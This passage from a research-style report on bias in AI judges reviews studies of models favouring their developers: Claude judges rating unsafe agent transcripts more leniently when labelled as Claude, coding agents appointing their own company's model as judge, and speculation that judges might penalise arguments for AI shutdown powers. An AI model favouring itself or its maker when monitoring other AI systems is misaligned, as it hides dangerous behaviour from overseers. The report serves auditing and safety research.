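own-developer label effect = (score under its maker's name − score under a rival's name, from the judge) − (the same difference, from the neutral judges)

In the test on proofs, Claude Code picked the label claude-opus-3 more often than gpt-4o, by 11 percentage points. If neutral judges also preferred that label by, say, 6 points, only the other 5 would count as own-developer bias. This correction would not remove an effect caused by a judge's mistaken estimate that its developer's models are the best, though most auditors would want to know about that too.

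### Labels on transcripts of AI behaviour

Anthropic tests its judges for this bias because it uses Claude models to review how other Claude models behave in safety tests. If a Claude judge excused another Claude, those tests would miss dangerous behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 2026, describes a check that used artificial transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. A small model wrote all the transcripts, but the prompt attributed them to either Claude or another leading model. The judge then rated how safe the behaviour was.

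Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the model it was judging was presented as Claude, especially if the system prompt also identified Haiku as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an early version of Mythos Preview it was below 0.1 and not clearly different from zero.

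The bias didn't decline steadily with each release. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, tended to rate transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had produced them. Mythos 5 showed no significant effect. Opus 4.7 also preferred Claude labels in the spreadsheet test and raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, so it showed a bias of this kind in three different set-ups. Finding no significant bias in one version of a judge is therefore weak evidence that the next version will be unbiased.

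This check is closer to the subject of AI risk than the others, since the judge has to decide whether an AI system behaved safely. It may still understate the favouritism that would appear in an audit of opinions, because the fairness of an essay on AI licences is more open to interpretation than a clear violation, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions.

*The Quiet Bundling*, a report on the preferences of coding agents, found no clear sign that the agents favour code credited to themselves. Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3) graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, each with a random label that credited it to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude Code gave about the same grades to code labelled as Claude's and code labelled as Codex's, and Codex graded code with its own label only slightly higher. Both gave their best grades to code with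 the human label.

The type of task may explain why these results differ from those of Betley and colleagues. When a judge grades one piece of code at a time and the pieces clearly differ in quality, a label can do little to change the grade. A slight preference can determine the outcome if the judge has to choose the best of four nearly equal answers. The model version may matter too, since Opus 4.6 also showed very little favouritism in Anthropic's own check.

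The agents were far less neutral when they had to choose a judge. The researchers gave them 30 scenarios, including the certification of an election and a review of AI safety, and asked them to appoint models to decide each one. When they could name any model, both agents almost always appointed their own company's. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Codex generally accepted the advice, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time. Opus 4.6, the model Claude Code was running, did so only 7% of the time when the researchers called it directly, without Claude Code's instructions and tools.

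The software around a model can therefore have a much larger effect than the model. An auditor who asks a coding agent to build the scoring pipeline may get a judge from the agent's own company without noticing. A test of the bare model may also miss a bias that appears when the judge runs inside such a product, so the auditor should test the judge in the setup it will use to score the answers.

### Answers about the judge's own maker

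Finke and Casper provide the main evidence on whether an answer's topic matters. They collected news stories about seven companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They took most of the stories from the *New York Times* and from links on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, and added some that experts suggested or that they found by hand. After dropping stories without a full text, they had 206.

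Three models from each company answered questions about the stories. The 25 prompts included questions about whether the article was accurate, whether the user should boycott the company, and whether an employee should leave. Each answer had one judge, which rated its content, tone and omissions from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most favourable to the company. Finke and Casper rotated the judges across companies, so no company's models did all the judging for any one prompt or type of story.

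A high score for an xAI model on an xAI story isn't enough to show partiality. The story may be mild, the model may be kind to everyone, or the judge may be generous. The analysis allows for each of these:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × own + e

"Own" is +½ if the story is about the answering model's maker and −½ if it isn't, and e is random error. θ measures how much more favourable a model's answers are to its maker than to others, after everything else is accounted for. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model would reach 1 only if its answers were as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The ratings span four points, so a θ of 0.148 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point.

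The team then ran the same analysis for the judges. Here "own" is +½ if the story is about the judge's maker.

| Company | θ as answering model | θ as judge | 95% interval as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 | −0.023 to +0.022 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 | −0.012 to +0.045 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 | −0.023 to +0.013 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 | −0.013 to +0.017 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.010 to +0.038 |
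| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 | −0.016 to +0.020 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.019 to +0.013 |

At each of the four companies whose models favoured their maker when answering, the newest and most capable model did so least. DeepSeek's θ, for example, was 0.133 for V3.2 and 0.048 for V4 Pro. Companies may be correcting the problem, but Finke and Casper also say that newer models may detect tests more often and behave differently when they do.

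Some of the partiality appeared as doubt about whether a story was real. A keyword search found possible signs of such doubt in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. A model might treat a story as invented if it broke after the model's training ended, but adjusting for this only changed Anthropic's θ from 0.047 to 0.045.

Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasts. In a test called AI Bubble, the user considers investing in an AI company and asks how likely it is that the AI bubble will pop within five years. Depending on the wording, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was another company. In AGI Tweet, the user quotes a post arguing that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) and asks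 how likely it is that any company will build AGI with such models. Opus 4.7's estimate was 1 to 6 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic. The GPT models showed no consistent bias in either test, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google. The team developed most of its tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals.

Neither study establishes the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have trained its models to protect its reputation, that the habit may be a by-product of training (for instance on text written by employees), or that the models may have developed it themselves. Betley and colleagues point to the companies' written principles for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses the company's mission and commercial success, although it also says that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people.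 OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in its own right. These principles are consistent with the difference between Claude and GPT, but whether they explain it remains a conjecture.

These results are a reason to suspect the same models of bias when they act as judges, but a judge with a detailed rubric has much less freedom than a model giving a user advice. The different tendencies can also occur separately. Gemini models didn't favour Google in either study, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the largest label effects in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

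### How much the null result proves

The judge estimates in the table are all close to zero. For each of the four partial companies, the upper limit for its judges is below the 95% interval for its answering models. Anthropic's judges, for example, could have a θ of up to 0.013, while the interval for its answering models starts at 0.031. On the five-point scale, 0.013 corresponds to about 0.05 of a point. DeepSeek's result is the least certain, and its judges could have a bias of up to 0.18 of a point.

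Finke and Casper don't find the null result surprising. They argue that a biased judge would have had to guess which company's model wrote the answer, because the prompt didn't say. That would be a good reason to expect no favouritism towards the maker's models, but their formula tests for favouritism in stories about the maker. It compares these with stories about other companies, and the judge prompt names the company in the story. The null result is therefore stronger evidence than their explanation implies, since each judge was given its maker's name and still scored much like the others.

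This study leaves open whether judges favoured answers written by their own maker's models. To test this, "own" would have to be +½ whenever the judge and the answering model came from the same company. The existing data should allow this test because the judges were rotated. The answers also weren't fully anonymous. Two Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them, so a Claude judge could tell where those answers came from without recognising their style.

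The test of subject matter also has gaps. The ratings measure how kind an answer is to the company, not how good it is, so a biased judge could err in either direction. Suppose an answer describes a scandal at xAI in neutral terms. A judge that views xAI too favourably might find the tone harsh and give it a 2 where other judges give a 3. If another answer plays the scandal down, the same judge might consider it neutral and give it a 3 where others give a 4. Both errors lower the score, so the judge would appear strict with answers that defend its maker. But a judge could also read its own favourable view into an ambiguous answer and score it too high. The analysis would detect a consistent shift in either direction, but errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

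The test only shows whether a company's judges differ from the rest, so θ would not capture a bias that all the judges share. If every judge were equally protective of xAI, or too lenient towards AI companies in general, the estimate for "story" would absorb the difference.

A sceptical reader will care most about answers where one company made both the judge and the answering model, and the story is about that company. This happens when a company uses its own model to check what its chatbot tells people about the company. Finke and Casper pool these answers with answers from other companies' models. If a judge were lenient only in these cases, the pooled estimate would understate the effect there.

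Before the test began, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the candidate stories for relevance, reputational risk and controversy, and Finke and Casper used those scores to choose most of the final set. If Gemini had underrated the stories that were most damaging to Google, they might have been left out of the test. There is no obvious sign of this, since Gemini gave Google's stories an average risk score of 3.9 out of 10 and OpenAI's 3.7. But an analysis of the selected stories can't rule it out.

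The rubrics also left the judges little discretion. For the prompt about a boycott, an answer scores 1 for content if it recommends a boycott and 5 if it advises against one, so a judge's bias towards its maker is unlikely to change that score. Tone and omissions allow more interpretation, but the published estimates average all three ratings, so a bias that affected only the omissions rating would appear about a third as large. Separate estimates for each rating would be more useful to an auditor whose rubric covers whether an answer left out an important viewpoint.

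### A test with the names exchanged

An auditor could test the effect of subject matter more directly by changing only the company's name. Suppose an answer argues that AI developers need licences because a company released a model before its safety tests were complete. The auditor makes three versions, which name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and has a judge from each company score all of them. The incident should be invented, because a judge might otherwise mark an answer down for getting a real event wrong. The formula for labels then needs only a small change:

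own-developer subject effect = (score when the text criticises its maker − score when it criticises a rival, from the judge) − (the same difference, from the other judges)

All three versions support licences to the same degree, so they should get the same label on a stance scale. On a balance scale, a negative result would mean that the judge rates criticism of its maker as less fair than the same criticism of a rival. If a judge's scores for two versions of a text typically differ by 0.8 points, about 500 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in that judge. Comparing that judge with the others takes somewhat more answers. The auditor could also add answers that praise the companies, since a judge might mark down criticism of its maker without marking up praise.

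Even this test would miss bias on answers that affect a company's interests without naming it. A licensing rule can help some developers and hurt others, and political money linked to OpenAI and to Anthropic has gone to opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. If these interests influenced the judges, a GPT judge and a Claude judge should differ systematically on the same unlabelled answers about licences, and differ less on subjects where neither company has a stake. None of the studies here made that comparison. Researchers would also need human ratings to tell which judge was wrong.

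## Does a judge's own view of AI change its scores?

Comparing judges from several companies can expose a lean towards one developer, but not a view of AI that all the judges share. Suppose every available model tends to treat AI as promising and rules for AI as obstacles, and this tendency lowers each model's rating of an essay for AI licences by 0.3 points. Replacing a GPT judge with a Claude or DeepSeek judge would then remove none of the error. (A model's "view" here means a stable tendency in what it writes or how it scores, whatever the cause.)

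Judges do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated errors gives the same figure:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. The result can never exceed 1/r, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Choosing better judges may not help either, because the errors of highly accurate frontier judges were more strongly correlated, even across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, shared more errors.

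Judges can make the same errors without sharing an opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge were wrong in the same places. The possible reasons it lists include shared training, but also reading the rubric too literally, reluctance to give top marks, and disagreement among the human raters. The data couldn't show which of these was responsible. An auditor who finds that all judges underrate essays that favour AI licences would therefore still have to show that the cause is related to AI.

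### Where a view of AI could come from

A model could absorb a view of AI from its training text. If people write more enthusiastically than critically about AI, a model that learns from their writing will tend to do the same. Developers use much of the same text, so their models could end up sharing a view that no one intended. To support this explanation, researchers would need to find the view in a model before its developer trains it to be an assistant, and show that the view changes when they change the mix of opinions in the text.

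Developers could also train a preference into a model, on purpose or by rewarding answers that happen to express it. *AuditBench* (2026) did this on purpose, training models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including scepticism towards AI regulation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retained this behaviour after an audit in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored answers from 0 to 100 for opposition to regulation. Balanced answers and answers in favour of regulation both score 0, so the audit would miss a lean towards regulation. Evidence of a trained-in preference in a commercial model would be a lean that appears only after the developer's own training and that differs between developers with different aims.

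These two explanations are hard to separate in practice. In controlled experiments reported in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the later stages of training amplified imbalances of opinion in the training texts, so a slight lean in the texts could become a clear one in the finished model. Preferences also passed from one model to another through distillation, which is training one model on another's output. If several companies' models have the same lean, some may have acquired it from others this way.

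The third possibility is that a judge acts in its own interest, for example by marking down an argument for licences because they would restrict systems like itself. If so, its scores should depend on what a rule does to AI systems, and not just on what it costs companies. An essay that supports letting a regulator shut down or retrain a model should lose more points than one that supports an equally strict reporting duty. The gap should also grow if the judge has reason to think its scores will influence policy. Even this pattern could have another explanation, because models learn from many stories in which machines resist being switched off, and might imitate those machines. None of the studies below offers evidence of such a pattern, and training can explain what they found.

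Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that system prompts may strengthen a model's tendency to favour AI, because they usually tell the model that it is an AI assistant. An auditor could easily check this by removing that statement from the judge's prompt.

### How models answer questions about AI

There is good evidence that models share some views on AI, at least when they answer questions. Trabelsi and colleagues ran three experiments on the same 11 models. In the first, they used 100 prompts that didn't mention AI to ask for top-five lists, such as the best fields to study or the best sectors to invest in. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Nobody knows how often AI belongs in such lists, so the team calls this result prominence, not bias. The prompts also asked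 for the best options at the moment, and another study they cite found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The salary experiment is more convincing because the models' estimates can be compared with actual pay. The models estimated the pay for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs in US government records, matched on factors including occupation, state, industry and wage level. They overestimated the pay for AI jobs by 11.0% and for the others by 3.5%. Trabelsi and colleagues then took 495 pairs of matched jobs and swapped only the titles. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

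In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials US college programmes had awarded. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes (95% interval: 13% to 46%). This makes it less likely that the models simply overrate everything high-tech. All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the degree estimates.

Models agree with each other about AI risk far more than experts do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey.

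| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because each model's figure is an average of five runs and each researcher answered once. The variation between runs suggests that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only about a quarter of the researchers' figure. Newer models also agree more closely with one another. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date.

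Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgements. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may be repeating an average of what people have published, adjusted by their developers' training. But the typical estimate still varied with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk used a single English prompt, so it's unclear how much the 10% depends on the wording.

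The models agree about other subjects too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics and then rate how far they agreed with each one. When the source was hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. The clearest exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%. Where a developer is based therefore does affect a model's opinions on some questions, but an auditor can't assume that it will affect the model's opinions on AI.

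These findings don't show which side of a debate on regulation a judge would favour. A judge that overrates AI's economic prospects might score arguments against licences higher, while one that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, twice the researchers' median, might score arguments for them higher. The same model can have both tendencies, so auditors need to measure something more specific than whether it is "pro-AI".

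The survey suggests that a judge could score answers about risk unfairly if it treats its own typical estimate as the sensible middle. It may rate an answer that puts the risk at 1% as complacent and one that puts it at 50% as alarmist, although both figures are well within the range of expert opinion. The models also named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of their answers, and malicious use in almost none. A judge with the same tendency might mark an answer about terrorists using AI as incomplete, even if it is fair to both sides of the debate.

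A model's stated view may not affect its other work. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared models' stated opinions with the slant they added when improving people's posts. Models from different families stated similar opinions and added similar slants. On atheism, however, they expressed a positive opinion but tended to shift the posts against it. Asking a judge what it thinks of AI licences is therefore no substitute for examining how it scores essays about them.

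### Do opinions affect ratings on other subjects?

Models can be neutral when they answer a question and still take sides when they judge arguments about it. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to public controversies. Five models answered the questions directly, with "debatable" as one of the options. The same models then judged pairs of texts of up to 100 words, one arguing for each side. A separate check ensured that neither text conceded to the other side, and the team reversed the order of the texts in half of the cases. The judges could declare a tie, but they took a side much more often than they had when answering.

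This doesn't prove that the judges were applying their own opinions. One of the two texts may have been better, and the judges did pay attention to reasoning and presentation. When the team replaced the texts with single words such as "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and mostly stayed neutral. Its preferences may have depended on the arguments, or the scores may have been too low to show a preference. The team's debate experiments provide stronger evidence for an effect of opinion. Models that judged a debate between two other models tended to keep their initial stance, whichever models were debating.

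*PoliticsBench* used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because Grok had seemed the furthest right in early experiments, GPT the furthest left, and Claude somewhere between. The three judges gave the balanced control answer a left-leaning score, which at first looks like a shared opinion. If each judge had measured the text against its own position, Grok should have placed it further left than GPT did, but the three scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points on a 200-point scale.

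The rubric is at least as plausible a cause as the judges' opinions. Judges rated each answer on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, in pairs such as tradition and progress. One pair is moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism. If nuanced pragmatism counts as liberal, as the order of the list suggests, a balanced answer gets liberal points for being balanced. The check also used only one balanced answer, which may have leaned slightly left. An auditor who found a similar offset in answers about AI licences should rule out these explanations before blaming the judges' opinions.

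Hiding the subject from the judge is a better way to find out whether its opinion affects its scores. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) did this with international conflicts in *Poli-Bias*. They gave seven models descriptions of the same military action with the attacker and the target swapped, for example Russia attacking Ukraine and Ukraine attacking Russia. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers and rated from 0 to 15 how unequally they treated the countries. It also rated 1,050 pairs of answers a second time, with the countries called X and Y and other clues removed.

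Hiding the countries' names lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by 0.25 points on average, and for fictional countries by 0.05. The effect of knowing the countries is therefore 0.20 points, which is very small. A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked the audited models almost identically.

The verdicts on which country an answer favoured were less stable. When the judge couldn't see the names, the share of verdicts in a country's favour moved closer to an even split for 11 of 24 countries. Israel's share fell from 78% to 50%, the United States' from 79% to 54%, and Ukraine's only from 82% to 72%. Abboud and colleagues point out that this could be due to the judge's opinions or to legitimate background knowledge that it could no longer use. Either way, a judge can measure reliably how uneven the answers are, but much less reliably whom they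 favour. An auditor who wants to know whether chatbots favour AI licences needs the second measure.

Masking would be harder with answers about AI. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the country names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45% of the active conflicts. When they also removed leaders, capitals and characteristic places, this fell to 10%. An essay on AI licences mentions chatbots, training runs and data centres, and removing those references may leave little to judge.

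Chalkidis comes closest to testing judges on AI policy. The scale for AI runs from large benefits, permissive deployment and voluntary standards to serious harms and binding obligations on developers. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro from China, Mistral Large 3 from the EU and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from the US. Across all six topics, their agreement was 0.91 for answers to templated prompts and 0.82 for answers to model-written prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

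DeepSeek differed most from the other two judges, but on AI its average scores were always within 0.16 points of the panel's majority verdict, on a scale from −2 to +2. The gaps were largest for answers to sceptical users who wanted information, which DeepSeek scored as slightly less sceptical than the majority did. These figures slightly understate the disagreement, because DeepSeek's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, the choice among these three judges probably had little effect on the results for AI.

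This comparison would not reveal a view shared by all three judges. When the user took no side on AI, both audited models, GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, scored within about a quarter of a point of neutral, but that result is reliable only if the judges score neutrality correctly. If all three scored mildly permissive answers as balanced, a model that leaned towards permissive rules would look neutral.

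Judges seem to disagree mostly about whether a response counts as neutral. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges decided whether a model had agreed with a claim, disagreed or stayed neutral in 300 conversations. At least three of them gave the same verdict in 91% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about borderline cases. Grok 4.2 differed most from the others, probably because it called more conversations neutral.

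A narrow question probably leaves less room for opinion than a general one. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 19 judges compare answers both overall and on specific attributes. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attributes when they picked the same winner and on 85.9% when they picked different winners, so even judges who disagreed about the winner mostly described the answers in the same way. If the same is true of answers about AI, a judge's view of AI should have less effect on how it labels the side an essay takes than on which essay it considers better. But agreement on attributes doesn't show that the judges were right about them.

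### Swapping AI for another technology

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a judge's view of AI changes its scores for answers about AI risk or regulation. Researchers could build such a test from the designs above by taking arguments that make sense for more than one technology and changing only the technology they name.

Suppose AI is compared with gene therapy. One short essay argues that developers should need a licence because companies racing to be first will cut corners on testing. A matching essay argues that they should not, because the cost would drive out small developers and leave the market to large firms. Each essay has an AI version and a gene therapy version, which differ only in the name of the technology. As in the study by Radharapu and colleagues, the essays should be about equally long and concede nothing to the other side. If the judge compares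 essays in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders.

The test compares two differences:

AI-specific effect = (score for licences − score against licences, AI version) − (the same difference, comparison version)

Suppose a judge gives the AI essay for licences 6.9 out of 10 and the one against 7.4, and gives both gene therapy essays 7.3. The gap is −0.5 for AI and 0 for gene therapy, so the effect is −0.5. The case for licences loses half a point relative to the case against when the technology is AI. A judge biased against all regulation would mark down the case for licences in both versions, so subtracting one gap from the other would cancel out that bias, along with any difference in writing quality between the two essays. The calculation is the same on a stance scale.

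If individual scores are typically off by 0.8 points, the test needs about 500 sets of four essays for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect. The essays should cover many different arguments, because 500 variations on one argument would only show how the judge treats that argument.

A judge may also have a view on the technology used for comparison, such as gene therapy, so it would help to use several, including nuclear reactors, drones and new medicines. Researchers could also invent a technology, as Abboud and colleagues did with countries, but their invented names weren't neutral. Of the answers that favoured one of the fictional countries Aurelia and Ferrum over the other, 76% favoured Aurelia, perhaps because of how the names sound.

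The test also needs a baseline for changes that have nothing to do with AI. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of some prompts, without swapping the countries, the judge gave the pairs of answers an average inequality score of 2.54. Swapping the countries raised the average to 3.78, so about two-thirds of the apparent bias appeared without any change of country. The equivalent in a test of judges would be to reword a neutral sentence in each essay and measure how much the scores change.

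A result close to zero could mean that judges' views don't affect their scores, or that the test isn't sensitive enough. To help tell which, researchers could compare scores for the same essays from the AuditBench model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation and the original model it was made from. If the sceptical version marks down the case for AI licences more than the original does, a trained-in view can affect scores, and the test can detect it. If the two give the same scores, the rubric may be preventing the view from affecting them, or the scepticism may only appear when the model discusses policy with a user.

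With a few changes, the same essays could help identify where a judge's view comes from. Scores from earlier and later stages of a model's training would show when the effect appears. To look for signs of the AI's own interest, researchers could compare scores for essays supporting a power to shut down AI systems with scores for essays supporting an equally costly reporting duty. The comparison technology would help here too, because a judge might object to shutdown powers over any industry.

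The swap can't show which of the two scores is wrong, because an argument may be stronger for one technology than for the other. Gene therapies, for example, go through clinical trials that have no exact counterpart for AI, so a claim about inadequate testing may be fairer in one version than the other. To find out which score is wrong, people would have to rate the same essays, and they have opinions on AI too.

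Answers that estimate the risk of extinction need a different test, because the question hardly makes sense for most other technologies. Researchers could write one careful answer, produce versions that put the risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and ask judges from several companies how balanced each version is. If the scores were highest at 5%, the judges might be following the median of the researchers' survey. If they were highest at 10%, the estimate that models usually give, that would suggest the judges treat their own estimate as neutral.

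## Checking judges against human annotators

To find out which of a judge's scores are wrong, auditors usually run a validation study, in which people label a sample of the answers the judge scored. These serve as gold labels, though auditors have to check them too.

### Running a validation study

The licence audit described at the start had 4,900 usable answers from one model. Suppose the auditor can afford human labels for 200 of them. A plain random sample would include only about six of the 150 answers that the judge labelled 5, too few to tell whether it uses that label correctly. In a stratified sample, the auditor decides in advance how many answers to take from each group, for instance 40 from each of the five labels. If the audit covers several topics and models, the auditor should stratify by those as well, because a judge can be accurate on one topic or model and inaccurate on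 another.

A stratified sample distorts the overall figures until the auditor weights each score by its share of the full set. Suppose people confirm 90% of the judge's ones and fives, 80% of its threes, and 70% of its twos and fours. The plain average across the five scores is 80%. But twos make up 41% of the full set and fives only 3%, so the expected agreement across all 4,900 answers is 76%.

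Several people then label every answer independently. They shouldn't see the name of the audited model or the judge's scores, which might influence theirs. They should also use the same rubric as the judge, but researchers often neglect this. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries. The original annotators had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Only one of the three papers gave the judge the original definition of fluency, and the scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. When a judge disagrees with people after changes like these, nobody can tell whether it misread the text or was following different instructions.

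Annotators often discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label. The auditor should keep the labels from before the discussion, because the final labels don't show how many were disputed. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers marked biased words in news statements. All three marked 119 words, and they discussed another 97 that only two of them had marked.

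The sample should also exclude answers the auditor used to choose the judge's prompt, so that the result doesn't overstate how well the judge performs, as it probably did in IssueBench.

### Kappa, alpha and rank correlation

Chance can account for much of a high percent agreement, as it did when Claude and GPT-5 rated even-handedness. Suppose a judge and a person each sort 100 answers about AI licences into "neutral" and "one-sided". Each calls 75 of them neutral, and they agree on 80. Two raters who handed out labels at random in these proportions would both say "neutral" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the answers and both say "one-sided" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 37.5% the raters achieved:

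kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

This is so much lower than 80% because most of the agreement was on neutral answers. The two raters agreed on 65 neutral answers and 15 one-sided ones, so the person confirmed only 15 of the 25 answers that the judge had called one-sided. An auditor who mainly wants to count one-sided answers couldn't rely on this judge.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If both raters had called 50 answers neutral instead of 75, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A judge can therefore get a lower kappa on a topic where most answers are neutral, even if it makes no more mistakes there.

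In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point stance scale, that is a poor fit, since confusing a 1 with a 2 is a quibble and confusing a 1 with a 5 is a blunder. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance between labels into account. It also works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

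On a numerical scale, the disagreement between two ratings is usually the square of their difference. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark of contradictions between political statements, used an ordered version of alpha for five degrees of inconsistency and an unordered version for three categories, one of which was "unrelated". A stance audit could likewise use the ordered version for labels 1 to 5 and the unordered version for whether the model answered or refused.

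A rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho, compares only how two raters order the answers, so it is useful when the judge and the people have used different scales, such as 0 to 100 and 1 to 5. Constant errors don't affect it, or any other correlation, but they do lower alpha. If a judge scores every answer exactly one point higher than people do, and the human scores have a standard deviation of one point, alpha is 0.6 instead of 1. Alpha is therefore the better choice for an audit that reports how far a model is from neutral. The auditor should also report the average of the judge's score minus the human score, to show the direction of the errors.

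Each of these figures needs to be compared with how well human annotators agree with each other. In Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, three researchers sorted news posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict into seven categories, such as "biased against Israel" and "unbiased". Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5's kappa against the human labels was only 0.338 when it had no guidelines. Without the figure for agreement among the researchers, a reader might have blamed GPT-5's low score on vague categories. The model did substantially better once the prompt included definitions of the labels, which the researchers had been able to consult throughout.

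When human annotators often disagree with each other, the auditor should improve the rubric and test the judge again rather than accept a weak judge. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human labels can look inflated when the annotators are very unsure.

### Two recent checks of stance judges

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots shift their political stance to match the wording of a question. Three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) scored the written answers on a five-point scale, and the team used the median score. Three annotators from the research team then labelled 200 answers, 20 on each of ten topics. The team chose these answers without regard to the judges' scores or how much they agreed. In the table, "same side" means that both raters placed an answer in the same category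 (for, neutral or against).

| Comparison | Correlation | Same score | Within one point | Same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three people and median of three judges | 0.85 | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Two people (average of three pairs) | 0.77 | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| Two judges (average of three pairs) | 0.79 | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |

It would be easy to conclude that the judges agree with people better than people agree with each other. But a median of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so the 0.85 and the 0.77 aren't comparable. A standard formula predicts how well two panels of k people would correlate if single people correlate at r:

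panel correlation = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For k = 3 and r = 0.77, the formula gives 0.91. This is only approximate for medians, because the formula is for averages. The three judges therefore matched the human panel well, but probably not quite as well as three more people would have.

These figures are good enough to support the study's averages. Nearly all the scores were within a point of the human ones. The main effects hardly depended on the judge. Each judge's scores alone showed that every model shifted towards the wording of the question, and single-judge estimates differed from the panel's by only 0.09 points on average.

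Counting the answers on each side is riskier than averaging their lean, because people and judges put about one in five answers in different categories. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also measured how often politically loaded terms made a model switch sides on an issue. For the same answers from the seven models with downloadable weights, the rate was 7.8% with Command A as the judge and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. Similarly, an audit of answers about AI licences could get the average lean right, but the share of answers classed as "against licences" could more than double with a different judge.

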